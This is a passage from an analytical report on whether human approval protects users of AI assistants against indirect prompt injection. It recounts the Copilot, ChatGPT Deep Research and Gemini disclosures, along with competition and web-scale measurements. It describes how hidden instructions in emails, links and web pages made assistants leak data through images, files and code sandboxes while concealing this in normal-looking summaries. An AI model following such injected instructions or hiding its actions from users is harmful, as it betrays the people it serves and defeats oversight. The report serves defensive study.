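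The value of *f* depends on what attackers do as well as on the product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 attempts try to send an email, which always triggers a request, and the other 60 use an image, which never does. Then *f* is 0.4, and a careful person with a *b* of 0.9 stops 36 attempts. Once attackers learn that images don't trigger a request, they can all use images, and *f* falls to zero even though neither the product nor the person has changed. The vendor might still block the images, but the formula doesn't include that safeguard.

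Settings also change *f*. Each time the person chooses "Don't ask again", *f* falls for the rest of the conversation. On several of Claude Code's paid plans, Anthropic now starts sessions in a mode where a classifier decides most requests that would otherwise go to the person. This makes the person's own *f* much smaller, even if the classifier decides well.

Asking the person about every action would raise *f* to one, but *b* may then fall. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a programming agent might propose. The simulated reviewer judged the first few perfectly and then became less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring, sending it every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, which implies that *b* was 0.43. The best policy sent it 64% of all actions and let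 42% of the dangerous ones through.

Turan is clear that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and isn't evidence about real people. The simulation does show that improving *f* can worsen *b*, and vice versa, so a designer who improves one can't safely assume the other will stay the same.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. That figure covers all requests, most of which are presumably harmless, so it does not show that *b* is 7%.

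### The person still reads the answer

One might object that the employee hasn't dropped out, because she asked for the summary, is at her desk, and will read what the assistant produces. On this view, she has a fair chance of noticing if something has gone wrong.

Sometimes she notices a problem when she reads the answer. If the summary contained a strange link or left out a meeting she remembered, she might become suspicious and call her IT department. She could also catch a false deadline before passing it on. So reading the answer is a real human check on harm that hasn't happened yet.

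By reading the assistant's answer, the user can't prevent harm that has already happened or recover data that has already been sent out. An image can load and leak data as soon as the app displays the answer, before she has read the first line. A scheduled task may have finished hours before she looks at its result.

The answer may also look normal. Dziemian and colleagues tested this in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker generally had to get the model to take a particular harmful action without revealing it in the final answer. A program checked for the action in most scenarios, and in 34 of the 41 an automated judge also scored the final answer, including on whether it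 concealed the attack.

In a scenario close to the employee's Friday, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains an injected instruction. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary of the other messages and has no reason to look for the missing one.

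The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seventeenfold difference suggests that developers can do a lot to make models more resistant, even without the strict boundary that David C says is missing.

These rates don't show how often such attacks happen in offices. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. A stranger writing to the employee would have neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Newer models may also do better. The competition didn't measure whether real users would have noticed anything, because an automated judge decided whether an answer looked innocent. A user expecting news about that deadline might well have noticed something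 wrong.

She would have to be expecting it, though, because nothing in the summary would prompt the question. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring bias, people's tendency to agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own view. The employee has no view of her own about the messages she hasn't read. Mitchell and colleagues argue that keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". The employee would therefore need to know, before the app displayed the answer, which emails the assistant had used.

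## What did the Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosures show?

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants that could have let an outsider take a user's private data. The assistants were finished products with defenses already in place. The researchers described what the victim would have had to do in each case, and in the worst cases she would only have had to ask Copilot a question about her work.

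Researchers who find a flaw like this usually report it to the vendor privately and publish once the vendor has fixed it. The flaw generally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and often a severity score from 0 to 10.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security, an AI security company, found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with the problem (SiliconANGLE, 2025), then published them on 11 June.

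The attack began when someone outside the company sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, nothing happened until she asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as taking a leave of absence. Copilot's search then returned the email, and the model followed its instructions.

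The employee had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email, so a colleague who never used Copilot would have been safe from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* therefore slightly overstates the case when it reports that the attack worked "without relying on specific user behavior". But most employees eventually ask about leave, and the employee would have had no reason to think the question risky.

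The instructions could make Copilot collect secrets and personal details from its earlier chats with the employee and send them to the attacker's server. Anything else in Copilot's context could also leak, including any documents and messages it had fetched to answer her.

EchoLeak got past several automated defenses that should have stopped it. Reddy and Gujral list a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed links from answers, and a browser rule limiting the sites from which the page could load content. Copilot had no later step at which it would have asked the employee anything. The remedies that Reddy and Gujral highlight don't involve her either. They include separating untrusted text from the rest of the prompt and restricting access to data according to where a piece of text came from. This focus seems right, since the employee had no useful part in the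 original attack.

Microsoft published an advisory on the same day as Aim. It classified the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3, as critical, and told customers that it had fixed it on its own servers and they did not need to do anything. Microsoft also said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is better placed than anyone else to know, but it also has an interest in saying so.

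Aim presented EchoLeak as the first known zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, but whether it was first depends on what one counts. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products", and two years earlier Embrace The Red had reported a no-click leak to Microsoft. EchoLeak matters more for its target than for its novelty. An outsider without an account could reach a large company's internal data with one email, through a product that Microsoft had specifically defended against injected instructions.

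The flaw existed for months after Aim reported it, without customers knowing. Keeping it secret was sensible, because publishing early would have helped attackers. But it also left administrators with no particular reason to restrict Copilot or search its logs, even though vendors present administrators as a layer of human oversight.

### Flaws that needed a click

A year later, the security company Varonis published two attacks that started only when the victim clicked a link. *SearchLeak* (2026), dated 15 June, describes an attack on the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained a request. When the victim clicked, Copilot carried out the request as if she had typed it.

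The hostile text therefore arrived in the link, not in something Copilot had read by itself. Copilot then searched the victim's data, and an image in its answer sent part of what it found to the attacker while the answer was still appearing on the screen. This could include meeting notes, salary information or any other file the victim had access to. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes one-time login codes and password-reset links as the most urgent targets, since they are often valid for only a few minutes.

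Ignoring the stranger's message would have protected an employee from SearchLeak, but not from EchoLeak. SearchLeak still required her to click a link, but that decision was a weak safeguard. People usually judge a link by where it leads, and this one led to Microsoft, so automatic link filters were also unlikely to block it. The employee would have thought she was deciding whether to open a page, without knowing that her click would also start a search of her mail.

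After the click, the user might have seen Copilot "thinking" briefly and then perhaps an odd answer. Varonis advises users to report it if Copilot starts searching their email without being asked. Such a report could help a security team investigate, but the attacker would already have the data.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, fixed it on its servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use. Its standard severity score was only 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the attack requiring a click.

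Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a similar attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The request in the link ran without confirmation as soon as the page loaded. If the victim had connected a Gmail or Google Drive account, Copilot could search it and send out what it found. In one test, it retrieved an email containing a password.

Once the request was running, it finished even if the victim closed the tab immediately, so someone who regretted the click was unlikely to think of a way to stop it. Victims also would not have had time to follow Varonis's sensible advice to read any prompt that a link has filled in before it runs.

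CoSnitch also included a flaw that did not need the special link. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page that contained hidden instructions, Copilot would save those instructions in its long-term memory and give her a normal-looking summary. The instructions would then affect her later conversations, even if she changed her password. Choosing the page herself did not protect her, because she could not see all of it. She could find and delete the instructions in the memory settings, but Varonis thinks most users never look there.

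Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix about eight months later. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the severity score as 8.8 and says that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers without disclosing how. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Varonis reported Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack on the same product, in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it somewhat faster, in January 2026.

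CoSnitch and SearchLeak both needed one click, yet their severity scores differ by more than two points. A severity score combines many factors, so it is a poor guide to how much control the victim had.

In May 2026, Willison (2026) described a flaw in Copilot Cowork that depended on a gap in its approval rules. Cowork normally asks before it sends email, but it could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking. These messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening one could pass data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files, even though a message to oneself seems harmless. The user still had to open the email, but few people would treat opening an email from their own assistant as a security decision.

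### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that again needed no click. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), writes that ReLeak began much like EchoLeak, with Copilot retrieving an unopened email while answering an ordinary question. The employee did not have to grant any extra permission.

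The attacks then took data out in different ways, each using something that Copilot could do for its user.

One of the disclosed attacks used an image that loaded automatically. The image's address contained private data, which Bing, Microsoft's search engine, passed on to the attacker's server. SearchLeak had also sent data out through Bing, but only after a click.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Copilot saved a document containing a link with private data in the address, and Microsoft's own background processing followed the link. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. According to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), this happened even though the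 user never opened the saved file.

The delay gave the employee a few minutes in which she might have prevented the leak by noticing the unfamiliar document and deleting it. But she would have had to be suspicious of a file that her own assistant had just made, and she could just as well have left her computer by then.

The last attack used Copilot's ability to write and run short programs in an isolated environment. Cato got such a program to send data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation says the environment has no network access. This flaw first received a severity score of 7.4, later raised to 8.6.

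Asking for approval before each of these steps probably would not have helped much. The employee would have seen Copilot asking to display an image, save a document or run some code, any of which could plausibly be part of answering a question. To recognize the attack, she would have needed to see the data hidden in the image's address, or the email that had put it there. In the earlier formula, the approval requests would have raised *f* but left *b* low.

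Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. It made all the fixes on its own servers and told customers in its advisory that they did not need to act. A server-side fix protects every customer at once, including those who would have been slow to install an update, but the employee may never learn that the flaw existed.

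When Cato published, the public CVE entries for the image and file flaws were still empty placeholders, so security staff could not yet use them to learn more than the researchers had reported.

### Whether there has been "too little progress"

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the Cato team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The team complained that Copilot still could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's defenses against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks.

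The image attack is good evidence for Willison's observation that vendors block only the route that a disclosed attack used. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June 2026. Within about two months, Cato reported another leak that used images and Bing, and this one did not need a click. Microsoft's fix had not closed off the general route through images and Bing.

Faisal points out that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability became another way for data to leave. EchoLeak had already used images, so they were hardly a new danger by 2026. But a company that keeps adding features could steadily improve its defenses and still have as many routes for data to leave as when it started.

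However, three successful attacks can't show whether Copilot had become harder to attack. Copilot refused some of the attempts by Cato's researchers, who directed AI agents to write test scenarios, analyze the refusals and adjust the next attempt. If EchoLeak took a few attempts and ReLeak took thousands, Microsoft would have made considerable progress without yet making the product safe. Cato also sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits commercially from a verdict of slow progress. That is a reason to check its evidence, which is strong on the central point that the injection defenses failed again.

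Microsoft fixed the ReLeak code flaw in about seven weeks at most, much faster than EchoLeak, but CoSnitch took eight months to fix in the same year. These few repair times can't establish a trend in either direction, because the flaws differed in difficulty and one was in a consumer product.

### What a demonstration can prove

Vendors make general promises that users stay in control, and a single counterexample refutes such a promise, even if the attack is rare. EchoLeak and ReLeak are both counterexamples. Between the email arriving and the data leaving, Copilot never gave the employee a chance to see and change what was about to happen. Her presence at the keyboard did not protect her, and her own question triggered the attack.

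The user could have decided not to use Copilot, but it would be odd to call that oversight. She would have had to give up the product to avoid a risk that nobody had told her about.

The proof covers only the versions the researchers tested. Microsoft has since closed these routes, and Faisal reasonably puts the remaining risk from these exact flaws at close to zero. But customers did not have to do anything for the fixes to take effect, so the fixes probably did not give the employee any new decision to make. If researchers find another route, she is likely to be in the same position as before.

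These disclosures can't show how often such attacks happen in a working office. A researcher demonstrating a flaw plays both the attacker and the victim, and can keep trying until the attack works. A real attacker would need the email to reach the mailbox, the employee to ask a suitable question, the search to return the email and the model to follow the instructions in it.

The number of disclosures can't be treated as a rate, because it depends on how many people are looking for flaws and how good their tools are. The disclosures also include less famous cases. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice issued on 7 May, covers a further flaw that has its own CVE number but no memorable name.

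There is also no known victim of EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak. How encouraging this is depends on who could have noticed an attack. Microsoft gave the assurance for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and it could examine its own systems. Faisal's article credits the assurance about ReLeak to Microsoft in the introduction but to Cato in the main text, and Antipov also credits it to Cato. Cato does not run Copilot and would see much less. Varonis warns that CoSnitch's traffic looked the same as Copilot's ordinary requests for web pages. An attack like that could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

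The table below compares the attacks by what the user did and saw. It leaves out CoSnitch's memory flaw and the Cowork case. The time to a fix for ReLeak is a range because Cato submitted its reports over about three weeks.

| Attack | What started the reading | The user's only action | Approval request | What the user could see | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | A question that led Copilot to retrieve the email | Asking the question | None | Copilot's answer | At most about five months |
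| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | A request carried in a link | Clicking the link | None | Copilot "thinking", then perhaps an odd answer | Unknown, as Varonis gives no report date |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | A request carried in a link | Clicking the link | None | Copilot opening and running the request | About eight months |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | A question that led Copilot to retrieve the email | Asking the question | None | Copilot's answer | 87 to 109 days |
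| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | A question that led Copilot to retrieve the email | Asking the question | None | Copilot's answer and a new file | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | A question that led Copilot to retrieve the email | Asking the question | None | Copilot's answer | 28 to 50 days |

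## Have other assistants failed in the same way, and have criminals used it?

All of these flaws were in Microsoft's products, but researchers have found similar ones at OpenAI and Google, which suggests that they don't simply reflect how one company built its assistants. These flaws were again in finished products and triggered by an ordinary request from the user. The evidence that criminals have used them is much weaker.

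### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025, searches many sources and writes detailed reports. Users can also connect it to Gmail and ask about their mail. Radware, a cybersecurity company, found that an outsider could make the agent leak private data from a user's mailbox by sending that user a single email.

According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the attack began when the user asked for something like a summary of the day's emails. The agent read a hostile message along with the rest and followed instructions in it that the user couldn't see. It collected personal details, such as names and addresses, and opened a web address that passed them to the attacker.

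Radware's chief technology officer called this "the quintessential zero-click attack", but the user had to ask for the summary, so the attack depended on retrieved reading, as EchoLeak did.

ChatGPT did not ask the user to approve anything between reading the email and sending the data. A useful approval request would have been hard to design, because the agent sent the data by opening a web page, which research agents do all the time.

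Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but warned that the same technique could work with other connected sources, such as Google Drive and SharePoint.

### Leaks from the vendor's own servers

In EchoLeak, the employee's app sent data out when it loaded an image. A request like that starts on her computer and usually crosses her employer's network, where a security team can log or block connections to unfamiliar sites.

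Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers and opened the attacker's address from there, so the employee's computer communicated only with ChatGPT, as she and her employer expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* calls this service-side exfiltration and notes that a company's defenses can't detect it. Radware's director of threat research, Pascal Geenens, told Insurance Journal (2025) that if a corporate account was compromised, "the company wouldn’t even know information was leaving".

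If an employee misses an attack, her company's security staff can sometimes catch it from their own network records. Employers might count on this human check, but ShadowLeak removed it because only OpenAI could have noticed the outgoing request. The ReLeak attack that used saved files gave an attacker the same advantage, since Microsoft's background processing followed the link.

Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. This is less reassuring because Radware also said that business customers would find such an attack nearly impossible to detect, and Radware could hardly see more than they could. OpenAI could have checked its own records, but in its statement to The Record it discussed improving its safeguards and did not say whether it had looked for victims.

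### Gemini

A calendar is a convenient target for an attacker because people expect invitations from outside their company. *Invitation Is All You Need!*, published in August 2025, tested invitations whose titles contained instructions for Gemini. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about their meetings and it retrieved the calendar entries, including the hostile one.

In one demonstration, Gemini opened a Zoom video call on the user's Android phone. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, classifies this as spyware because it could stream video of the victim. It also notes that the attack wasn't guaranteed to work every time the user asked about the calendar.

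Some of the attacks took effect only after the user typed an ordinary word of thanks. A safeguard that checks only whether an action follows something the user said may not stop them. The user had sent a message just before the call opened, but was being polite and did not mean to permit anything. Gemini did not separately ask whether to open the call. Google has since introduced protections against these attacks.

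Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that a second flaw, GeminiJack, affected Google's Gemini Enterprise (a set of corporate assistant tools) and Vertex AI Search (which companies use to build their own search systems). Noma Security, an AI security firm, found that an attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation.

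SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that GeminiJack needed no user interaction. But SC Media says the data in Noma's demonstration leaked after someone ran a search, so the assistant was again reading untrusted content that it had retrieved for a user's request. The user's browser sent the data out when it tried to load an image, and the user was not asked for approval first.

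Unlike ShadowLeak, GeminiJack sent data out through the user's own browser. An employer could in principle have spotted the image request, but it would have been easy to miss among the thousands that an office produces every hour.

Noma reported GeminiJack to Google in June 2025, and the two companies had resolved it by November. Google hasn't disclosed the technical details of the fix, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed how Gemini treats retrieved text or only closed the route through images.

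### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that the assistant didn't check whether the click was genuine, so another browser extension could fake one. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar.

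A forged user action triggered the reading here, not an incoming email. The victim also had to install the hostile extension first, which makes the attack harder to carry out than one that needs only an email address.

An approval setting did make a difference here. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, but critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently. Under the default setting, the user presumably had some chance to notice. She might also find it easier to refuse a task she never started than to spot a wrong detail in her own task.

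The other case involved programming agents from several vendors. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described a problem with llms.txt, a file that website owners use to point language models to useful pages. Researchers found files on 120 domains with references that nobody had claimed, so a criminal could claim one and wait for an agent to follow it. An agent would normally consult such a file while looking something up for a programmer, so this case also involves content that the agent retrieved. But making agents better at recognizing hostile instructions might not help, because the file is legitimate and the agent uses it as intended.

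The weakness therefore extends beyond Microsoft, which fits Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where no model resisted every attack. In ShadowLeak and both Gemini cases, as in EchoLeak, the user asked an innocent question and was never shown a request she could refuse.

### Demonstrations and real attempts

Researchers have demonstrated at least a dozen attacks on finished assistants, counting ReLeak as three. Most targeted Microsoft's products, perhaps partly because researchers give those products so much attention. In laboratory demonstrations, researchers normally attack their own accounts, as Radware did when it emailed itself.

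News reports sometimes blur the difference between a demonstration and a crime. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" which "looks to steal data from victims", but Cato's researchers built it.

An attempt in the wild is hostile text that someone has sent or posted where other people's assistants might read it. The best evidence of such attempts by email comes from Barracuda, an email security company, which published an analysis of a phishing campaign on 7 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that each email carried a password-protected attachment, which would lead to malware or the theft of the reader's login details. The emails also contained hidden text intended to make the reader's AI assistant present them as legitimate or urgent.

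Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that a careful employee may rightly ignore a suspicious email, then ask for a summary of her inbox and see the same email recommended by a tool she trusts.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority to its summary: changing a supplier's payment details. The assistant wouldn't have to send anything, because the employee reading the summary would make the change herself. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. This is good advice if the approver checks with the supplier, but an approver who relies on the same summary would add little protection.

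The campaign is still only an attempt. Barracuda didn't say how widespread it was, and Arntz notes that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the product processes the email.

Criminals can also buy tools for this purpose. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found advertisements on closed criminal forums in 2026 for programs that generate hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. In Proofpoint's example, which is similar to the attack in the Gemini study a year earlier, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it.

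An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint doubts that assistants would process one of the hidden PDF instructions as intended. It also thinks most criminals have little reason to change their methods while ordinary phishing against people works so well.

### How common hostile text is on the web

Anyone can search public web pages for injected instructions, but only the large email providers can search email on a similar scale. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. After checking the matches to exclude things like tutorials, they confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million.

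Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Websites (hosts) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
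| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting confidential information | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 instructions were aimed at anything like data theft, and 9 of those were only meant to make the assistant reveal its own standing instructions. Many of the others came from website owners who didn't want AI systems to use their content. Similarly, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens one of its articles with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in it.

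Khodayari and colleagues then tested how 13 models responded to such instructions when summarizing a page. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of tests when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These low rates are less reassuring for email, because sending more messages costs almost nothing. If 1% of messages worked, a criminal who emailed 10,000 assistants could still affect 100 of them.

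Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI agents away. It saw few attempts at data theft, and those were unsophisticated. Attackers did not seem to be using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it started small and may still be small.

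Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss a carefully worded attack. Google's search also excluded most social media. Neither search can show how much hostile text arrives by email, which matters most to the employee. But they suggest that Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* exaggerates when it describes the web as "filling up" with traps for AI agents.

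In a few web cases, the intent was clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement with hidden instructions for AI ad-review systems to approve it.

### Confirmed harm

None of the disclosures and attempts described here is known to have caused confirmed harm, which would require a real victim whose assistant followed the hostile text. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, for example, says its team knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the advertising scam succeeded against a working system.

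The count is at least a dozen demonstrations, a handful of clearly criminal attempts and no confirmed victims. The attempts are hard to count more exactly because the size of the campaign Barracuda reported is unknown.

The count of zero criminal cases is probably too low, because victims may be unable to see a theft and investigators may mistake its cause. If an employee changed a supplier's bank details because her AI assistant told her to, investigators would see that she had fallen for a false invoice and might never ask what the assistant had shown her. Still, if criminals were using office assistants to steal on a large scale, some victims or vendors would probably have noticed by now.

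### Firms that sell protection

Most of this evidence comes from companies that profit from concern about the threat. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* mentions Noma's claim that its own platform can "secure and govern your AI and Agents". Unit 42's article lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the threat before it describes the attacks in detail. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), an earlier article on attacks against AI tools, ends by promoting the company's email protection. A skeptic could reasonably suspect these firms of presenting rare tricks as an urgent danger.

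OpenAI confirmed Radware's report and repaired Deep Research, and Google worked with Noma for months on GeminiJack. Both companies had reason to dispute a false report about their own products, so their responses suggest that the reports were accurate. Google also acknowledges that fixing individual flaws doesn't end the problem. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you “solve” and move on", and that an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user.

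This reply is a convincing argument that the flaws existed, but it doesn't establish how often anyone would use them, since a sensible vendor fixes a serious flaw even if an attack seems unlikely. The firms' incentives matter much more for claims about frequency, which outsiders usually can't check. For instance, Unit 42 describes indirect injection as "actively weaponized", although it couldn't point to a successful use of the scam it featured most prominently.

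Khodayari and colleagues, two of whom work at a German research center for information security, measured how common injected instructions are and found few attempts at theft. Proofpoint, which sells email security, also concedes that the vast majority of reporting on such attacks so far has come from research and speculation. It predicts that this will soon change, but that forecast is less persuasive than the admission because only the forecast helps Proofpoint sell its products.

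## When people are asked, do they notice the dangerous request?

In EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the other attacks that needed no click, the user never received a request that she could refuse. If vendors made every harmful action wait for someone's approval, *f* in the earlier formula would be one, and the protection would depend entirely on *b*, the share of harmful requests that the person refuses.

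Long before AI assistants existed, researchers measured quantities like *b* by studying people who had to pick out a rare danger among many harmless signals. People do this well in some settings, but they did it very badly in the most direct test with an AI agent, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

By the early 1980s, computers ran many industrial processes that people had once run by hand. The operators stayed on to watch the computer and take over if something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people do this job badly. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

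A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval button has the same weakness, because an employee can click it without reading the request.

Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company automates a process because the computer does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the computer. If the computer works faster and takes more into account, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The employee who asks for a summary of her week is in much the same position, because she could check it properly only by reading the emails.

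The person asked to approve a request also lacks preparation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who receives an approval request is usually in the middle of other work and wants to get back to it.

Not all of this applies to AI assistants. A plant operator might wait hours for something to happen, while an approval request prompts the user to respond. The half-hour limit therefore applies best to someone watching an agent browse, as OpenAI's Operator required on email sites. A system that works faster than its overseer is hard to check whether the overseer is watching it or answering its approval requests.

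Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed studies of automation complacency, where people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention, as they normally do for an employee. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found a similar pattern for automation bias, the overreliance on a system's output that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions. Neither training nor instructions prevented it, which is discouraging for an employer who hopes to raise *b* with a training course. Automation bias also affected teams, so a second approver may be less of a safeguard than expected.

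### Browser warnings

Web browser warnings are a more hopeful precedent. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often Firefox and Chrome users clicked through a security warning to the website, using data from people who had agreed to share it with the browsers' makers. The data covered 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. An SSL warning, in the last row of the table, means that the browser could not verify the site's identity.

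| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. If *b* were as high for approval requests as it was for Firefox's malware warning, people would refuse about 93 of every 100 harmful actions. The data came from people doing their own tasks on their own computers, so it is hard to attribute the result to people being more careful in a laboratory.

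The malware and phishing warnings were almost never wrong, though, because the browser showed one only when the site was on a list of known dangers. SSL warnings often appeared because a harmless site's security was set up badly, and Akhawe and Felt could not separate those cases from real attacks. The 70.2% is therefore not an error rate, since some of the Chrome users who clicked through were making a sensible choice.

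An approval request resembles the SSL warning more than the malware warning. Nearly all requests are harmless, and the assistant usually asks because the action is of a certain type, not because it has found a problem. To match the malware warning's results, a product would have to know which requests were dangerous, and it could then block most of them.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome, an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the browser's SSL warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people clicked through those warnings 57.4% of the time. People also responded faster to the more common error, making about half of their decisions within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for more information on only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

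Technical skill didn't clearly make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, though the pattern did not hold for every warning. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be less averse to risk, but call for more research. The finding is still a reason not to assume that programmers will be unusually careful when an agent asks for permission.

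### Alerts in medical software

Medical software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of recommended care, such as vaccinations. Accepting an alert means following its advice. A clinician who overrides one is acting roughly like the employee who clicks Approve, since both go ahead with the original plan.

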